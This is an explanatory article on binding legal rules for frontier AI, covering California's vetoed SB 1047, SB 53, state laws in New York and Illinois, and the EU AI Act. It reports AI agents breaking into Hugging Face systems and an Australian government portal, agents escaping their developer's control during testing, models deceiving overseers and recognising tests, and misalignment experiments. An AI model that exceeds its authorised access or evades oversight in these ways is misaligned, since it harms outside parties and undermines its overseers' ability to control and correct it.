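# Binding Legal Rules on Powerful AI: The Arguments For and Against, and How Governments Respond to Safety Advocates

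## What binding rules on powerful AI are, and the basic case for and against them

A binding rule on powerful AI is a legal duty on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, enforced by a penalty, a court order or a power to stop the work. Such rules are recent and few, though California and the European Union have some. The US federal government under President Donald Trump has preferred a voluntary accord with the leading companies, which Trump called "morally binding", according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Such an accord is a public promise that no court or agency can enforce.

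Supporters of more binding rules include AI researchers, campaigners and some AI developers. Their main worry is that companies will build systems they cannot control. Some opponents doubt this danger, while others accept it but think that law is the wrong tool or that now is the wrong time for it.

### Which systems the rules are for

Most of the laws and bills aim at frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Because that level changes as the technology advances, it is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers use measurable proxies. A common one is a compute threshold, which triggers legal duties based on how many calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer used to train the model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's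 Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties it covers, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. California's 2025 law, SB 53, also uses revenue, treating a frontier developer as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

Any such threshold leaves the models below it uncovered. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

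### What loss of control means

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably correct or stop them. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose such as fraud or weapon design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, classes misuse as "malicious use" and loss of control as a malfunction. It allows for some overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape control.

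A developer can guard against misuse by refusing dangerous requests, monitoring its customers and limiting who gets access, but none of that helps if the trouble starts inside the company. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes such a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own training and testing. A rule that applied only once a company put a model on the market would have come too late. On paper, SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, according to an official analysis for the California State Assembly.

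The usual explanation for why an AI system would act against its makers' intentions is misalignment, meaning that its behaviour serves a goal that conflicts with what developers or users wanted. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding some outputs over others in training, rather than by writing the goals out, and the model may learn the wrong pattern. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly.

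Ordinary errors tend to shrink as a system becomes more competent, but misalignment can get worse, because a system that plans well also pursues a bad objective well. The UN panel makes this point in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Bengio and colleagues think a severe case would require two conditions besides misalignment. The system would need the capability to evade oversight and carry out long plans, and people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do damage.

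Definitions differ on how bad things must get before they count as loss of control, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found when they compared them. For Bengio and colleagues, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code does not require that the loss be irreversible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation (some harm, fairly easy to contain), bounded loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) and strict loss of control (permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction). The choice of definition matters for any duty to report, because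 the widest would overwhelm regulators with trivial faults, while the strictest would require a report only once it was too late to act.

### How far experts agree

Experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control over AI is. The International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, describes some experts who consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider catastrophe implausible because they think either that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree because they have different forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

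About the present, the same report was firmer. It judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement has aged. It drew on evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour and failed on longer ones. By July 2026 the UN panel was warning that agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, as Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026) reported. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), went further: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, and it also declined to treat the uncertainty as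 a sign that systems will stay controllable. (The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the February report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not fully independent witnesses.)

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take a more sceptical view of the laboratory science in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. This is perhaps surprising, because half the team list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as an affiliation. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The grades covered whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its findings would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction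 of the evidence and is not a probability. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

The two reviews also disagree about how much models know about their own situation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues judge that the evidence leans slightly against the broader property, situational awareness, because the positive studies cannot separate a model's knowledge about itself from memorised text. If Bengio and colleagues are right, a model may behave well during tests and differently afterwards, which would be a problem for any law that relies on testing.

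### The kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest

- Disclosure. The developer must publish information about its safety practices, which outsiders can then judge. The usual document is a safety framework, an account of which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires one, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains.
- Incident reporting. The developer must tell an authority about certain failures by a deadline. SB 53 allows 15 days. In the EU the limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.
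- Outside audit. An independent evaluator tests the model or inspects the company's practices. The EU's Code asks for this, with an exemption for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, as an online encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes.
- Liability. People who suffer harm sue, and a court makes the responsible company pay. Bengio and colleagues call it an open challenge to decide who is responsible when an AI agent does the harm, particularly when several agents interact.
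- Licensing. The developer may not train or release a model above a certain level until an authority approves. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill moves in this direction, since the Department of Energy would evaluate how likely loss of control is.
- Prohibition. A statute forbids an activity outright, or a court orders a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders has written a bill to "ban superintelligence", as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* records; superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary injunction to halt the development of ChatGPT, ASPI reports.

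The ranking is rough, because an audit that can block a release is effectively a licence, and large enough damages can deter a company as well as a ban. The tools also depend on one another. A licensing authority needs information, and the UN panel found in July 2026 that safety assurances still rest heavily on what developers choose to disclose, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

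### The case for law in three steps

The case for binding rules begins with the point that much of the harm from powerful AI falls on people outside the company that develops it. A developer collects the revenue from a faster release, while others bear part of the risk, which economists call an externality. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. The Australian public had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. The damage from a much larger accident could exceed everything a developer owns, so it could not pay in full even if a court found it liable.

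The second step is that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues describe how the expectation that moving early will bring a lasting lead pushes companies to spend less on safeguards. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this works.

Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each earns 8. If both rush, each earns 4, since accidents and lost trust reduce profits. If only one rushes, it takes most of the market and earns 10, while the careful one earns 2. The table gives A's earnings, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

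| | A is careful | A rushes | A rushes and pays a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is careful | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| B rushes | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without a penalty, A earns 2 more by rushing whatever B does (10 rather than 8 if B is careful, 4 rather than 2 if B rushes). The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 4 each, although both could have earned 8. Any certain penalty above 2 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 3, A earns more by being careful (8 rather than 7 if B is careful, 2 rather than 1 if B rushes), and so does B. Both developers are then careful and earn 8 each, and neither pays the penalty. This is one reason why a company might sincerely ask for a law that binds it. A mutual promise would not have the same effect, because each company would still gain 2 by breaking its word.

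The example also helps show where people disagree. If the regulator catches only half of all rushing, a penalty of 3 costs a rushing company 1.5 on average, so rushing is profitable again; the penalty would have to exceed 4 to deter it. If the law does not reach B's country, A may be careful and earn 2 while B rushes and earns 10. Bengio, speaking for himself, thinks countries have a shared interest in an agreement for this reason. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him as saying, "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, Fladgate reports. In the table, that would mean rushing alone earns less than 10. The table counts only what the developers earn, so it leaves out harm to outsiders, which would make rushing worse for society but no less attractive to A.

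The third step is that some harms cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. By their definition, a severe loss of control would also be irreversible or nearly so. For most products, a society can wait for accidents, learn from them and then legislate. Supporters of early rules argue that this approach fails when the first bad accident may leave no chance to correct course. Many of them also consider liability alone inadequate, because damages do little good after a harm that money cannot repair.

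### The main objections

Some critics reject one of these steps. Others grant all three and still oppose the rules.

- It is too early: lawmakers who act before the evidence is in may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, one half of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".
- It costs too much: tests, paperwork and delay use up money and time, and they hold back useful products in fields such as medicine and science.
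- It is unenforceable: most countries lack the technical capacity to evaluate frontier models themselves, as the UN panel found, and a company or a foreign laboratory can hide what an inspector does not know how to look for.
- It helps rivals: a country that slows its own developers may hand the lead to another, and even the AI company Anthropic has said that any slowdown must preserve America's lead over China, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*.
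- It entrenches large firms: only rich companies can afford heavy compliance, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions while they lobby for regulation could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports.
- It gives the state too much power: an official who can license or halt a general-purpose technology can also use that power to reward friends, punish critics or control what the public may use.

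## California's vetoed safety bill and the state laws that followed

Most of these objections had their first serious test in California in 2024, over SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district is home to the most prominent AI companies. It passed in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a much lighter law by the same senator, and New York and Illinois then passed similar ones. By the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies, Newsom wanted to revive several of the provisions he had vetoed.

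### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A separate test dealt with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Below that level the original developer generally remained responsible for altered copies, which the bill called derivatives. (The drafting was odd here. The definition of a fine-tuned derivative repeated the $10 million floor, so read literally it left out cheap fine-tuning, a well-known way to strip out a model's safeguards.)

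The bill defined its duties in terms of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Loss of control falls mainly under this last category. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

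Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy, and build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown requirement, which became known as the kill switch, covered the training run and every copy under the developer's control. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off their customers and identify any who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

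Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and testing. The developer made this judgement without needing an official's approval, so the rule was not a licensing requirement, but the attorney general could challenge the judgement in court.

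From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Reportable incidents would have included a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask for damages or an injunction. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider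 how its precautions compared with those of its rivals. A developer that tested about as carefully as its rivals would therefore have had a decent defence, even if they were all careless.

### Who took which side, and why Newsom vetoed it

The bill divided the AI field. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, Yoshua Bengio and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton campaigned for it, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic, which had pressed for amendments and got many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered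 California's position as the industry's global hub.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that AI's dangers needed addressing and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on firmer evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible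 AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

The complaints partly conflict. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to cover the small ones too, which would have burdened far more companies. But the point about size is fair, and it applies to every law that uses a compute threshold.

### What a compute threshold catches and misses

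A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold lets duties begin early. Data-centre records can confirm the figure afterwards. More computing has also tended to produce more capable models. But compute is only an input, and two developers can get very different results from the same amount.

Consider two invented models. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Model A has 1 trillion parameters, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

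6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Its developer has hardly tested it. Model B has only 100 billion parameters, but its developer trains it on 30 trillion well-chosen tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, takes another 10^25, for a total of 2.8 × 10^25. Tests show that B is much better than A at breaking into computer systems. Suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations.

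| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Cost of computing | $120 million | $28 million |
| Known hacking ability | Modest, from very few tests | Strong |
| Covered by SB 1047 | Yes | No |
| A frontier model under SB 53 | Yes | No |
| Above the EU's 10^25 threshold | Yes | Yes |

Compute works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger. Covering model A makes sense even if it turns out to be harmless, because nobody yet knows what it can do and the law requires its developer to find out. The compute trigger fails when it misses model B. Lawmakers could base the trigger on capability instead, but then a developer would have to test a model to learn whether the law required testing, and a company that preferred not to know could avoid the requirement by not testing.

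A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take one-eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, two years later. The dollar test in SB 1047 would have made this worse. If cloud prices halved, model A would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill, even though the model itself had not changed.

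The drafters of SB 1047 saw part of this problem and told a state agency to reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027. Under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists this among the law's weaknesses. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.)

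Newsom was therefore right about models like B. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies above a revenue limit, so it leaves out more developers than the vetoed bill did. The best defence is that a mistake about which developers to cover matters less when they must publish a document than when they face an audit and a lawsuit. SB 53 does improve the compute count in one respect, by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total.

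### Is the danger too speculative for a law?

Many opponents went further than Newsom and doubted the danger itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published some months after the veto. They use "normal" to include powerful technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through institutions that people controlled.

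Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use them. The last step is slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most costly, because such fields demand evidence of reliability. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

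From this they conclude that a system that misread its goals badly enough to cause a catastrophe would first have failed in many smaller ways, and nobody would have given it power over anything important. Where systems do get such power, they argue, people can limit what the systems can access, monitor them and build in fail-safes, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that experts' probability estimates have too little support to guide policy.

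They therefore prefer resilience to restriction. They argue that rules confining powerful AI to a few supervised companies would concentrate power, create single points of failure and become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They want governments to strengthen defences throughout society and gather better evidence, including by requiring transparency from developers. So the essay is a much stronger argument against a bill like SB 1047 than against SB 53.

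One answer is that people can start using AI before their institutions adopt it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individual professionals start using chatbots whatever their employers have decided. Another answer is that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the human pace that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may no longer hold where it matters most.

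The events of 2026 supplied a third and, to my mind harder, problem for the essay's view of safety.

Slow adoption protects the public only from AI systems that can't do harm until someone adopts them. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face even though no hospital or bank had adopted them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was an ordinary security failure, of the kind that ordinary precautions prevent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes it in much the same way. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. But if a leading company neglected ordinary precautions, that is a reason to make them compulsory.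 *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, notes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. The objection that it is too early to regulate has lost most of its force against rules on containment and cybersecurity. It remains stronger against rules justified only by the risk of human extinction, for which the evidence is still indirect.

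### Should the law govern uses instead of models?

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is part of a wider argument that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Nobody expects the motor's maker to guarantee that it will never end up in a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, defences work better where the context is available. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, while a spam filter can check the sender and the links.

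This is a good argument about misuse, though it does not rule out safeguards at both levels. It is much weaker on loss of control. In the Hugging Face case, no customer had asked for a break-in, so there was no harmful use to regulate. Only the developer can retrain a model or change the developer's own testing procedures. SB 1047 was also less indiscriminate than the veto message implied. A covered model remained covered when it wrote recipes, but the developer had to assess the model as a whole and had no extra duties for each recipe.

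The lawsuit still gives opponents of model rules some support, because it shows that general law could reach an AI developer. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which are far older than modern AI and apply to any business. But the suit came about four months after the attack, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators full details of the incidents it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

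### Would such duties end open-weight release?

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify them. University researchers and small companies depend heavily on these open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li and others warned that SB 1047 would stop their release. A developer that has published its weights cannot switch off other people's copies or prevent strangers from removing the safeguards. A prudent company would stop publishing weights if it were held responsible for what those strangers did.

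The final text addressed part of this worry. The shutdown duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", and anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough took over responsibility for the result. The bill also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member board that would have overseen the rules. The open models of the time were well below the threshold. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model in mid-2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the limit.

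The duty of reasonable care remained, and it extended to derivatives. If a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, its developer could do little to make it safe after publication, so the bill would in effect have forbidden publishing it. Supporters thought a safety law should do that. Developers of less dangerous models near the threshold would have faced uncertainty, because no court had yet decided what reasonable care meant for an AI developer. SB 1047 would have made open-weight releases legally riskier as open models grew, though the claim that it would end them was an exaggeration. SB 53 has no comparable duty, so the objection largely does not apply to it.

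### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out an approach that became known as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would follow the report's recommendations. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the bill further. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

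The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) compares with the vetoed bill as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Main duties fall on | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety document | Protocol that must satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Framework that the developer designs and must then follow |
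| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No rule |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

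SB 53 centres on a safety framework that each large developer must publish, including how it uses outside evaluators. The attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary commitment binding, but the company still chooses what to commit to and can limit its obligations by promising less. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

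The $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a penalty changed behaviour only if it exceeded the gain from rushing. A $1 million fine will seldom do that, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

Late amendments also narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new chapter does not cover an engineer outside the safety team who sees something alarming. That engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

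### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The changes brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to have frameworks, but they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

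Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Independent audits were also one of the main elements of SB 1047.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that operates in every state will probably follow the strictest version of each requirement, so New York's deadline may matter more than California's. Congress could still override all three laws, which is the subject of a separate dispute over pre-emption.

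### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so none are public. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Until the first summary appears, the lack of public reports does not show whether companies have filed any.

The largest developers had mostly published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and Anthropic issued a version written for the law in December 2025. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework prescribed for models with strong hacking abilities, Fortune reported. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording,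 which the company had written itself, was ambiguous.

The Hugging Face intrusion in July was the larger test. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that it did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. Under the statute, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also trigger a report, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that spent days inside another company's systems but physically hurt nobody could fall outside all three categories.

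Wiener called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the incident because its reporting rule did not require an injury, though OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm. It is harder to say whether the bill's security duties would have prevented the attack.

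The gap matters because the main purpose of SB 53 was to produce evidence for later laws. GovAI points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the companies' own announcements. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena the next month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The later complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under a reporting rule with a lower threshold, the state could have learned of such cases as they happened.

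### The vetoed provisions return

The incidents quickly changed the politics. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to cover serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose rules on outside evaluators, wider incident reporting and a kill switch. Wiener welcomed the order and said the 2024 framework was still guiding policy, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom had also just signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

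The resulting proposals, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further than the vetoed bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and the new plan would also let state officials order a shutdown in an emergency. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors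 and former employees.

Under SB 1047, each developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. To address this weakness, experts have proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

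Shutdown orders would also raise the question of open-weight models again, because an order to a developer cannot stop copies that other people already run. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom's administration has drafted the legislation, and the governor wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

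## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The EU already had some of the powers that California was considering in late 2026. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission (the EU's executive arm) demand access to a model, fine its developer and order the model off the European market. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had used only its mildest power under the Act, which is to request information.

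### Which models the Act covers

The Act places light duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to guidance from the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

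Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). It presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has such capabilities.

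A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, who need only a simple majority to send one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The power to designate smaller models addresses the complaint that a compute threshold misses small but dangerous ones. The Commission can also change the threshold, which it is now reviewing.

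Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from theft and intrusion.

A developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, several hundred times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53.

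### High-risk uses and the Digital Omnibus

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which people often confuse with its rules for models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is a property of a model, while high risk depends mainly on how AI is used. Software that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if it runs on a small, weak model. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a frontier model, the model's developer has the systemic-risk duties and the tool has to meet the high-risk requirements.

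| | Systemic-risk models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Purpose, such as hiring, credit or policing, or a role in a regulated product |
| Main duties fall on | The model's developer | The supplier of the finished system |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Commission can enforce from | 2 August 2026 | Mostly a task for national authorities |

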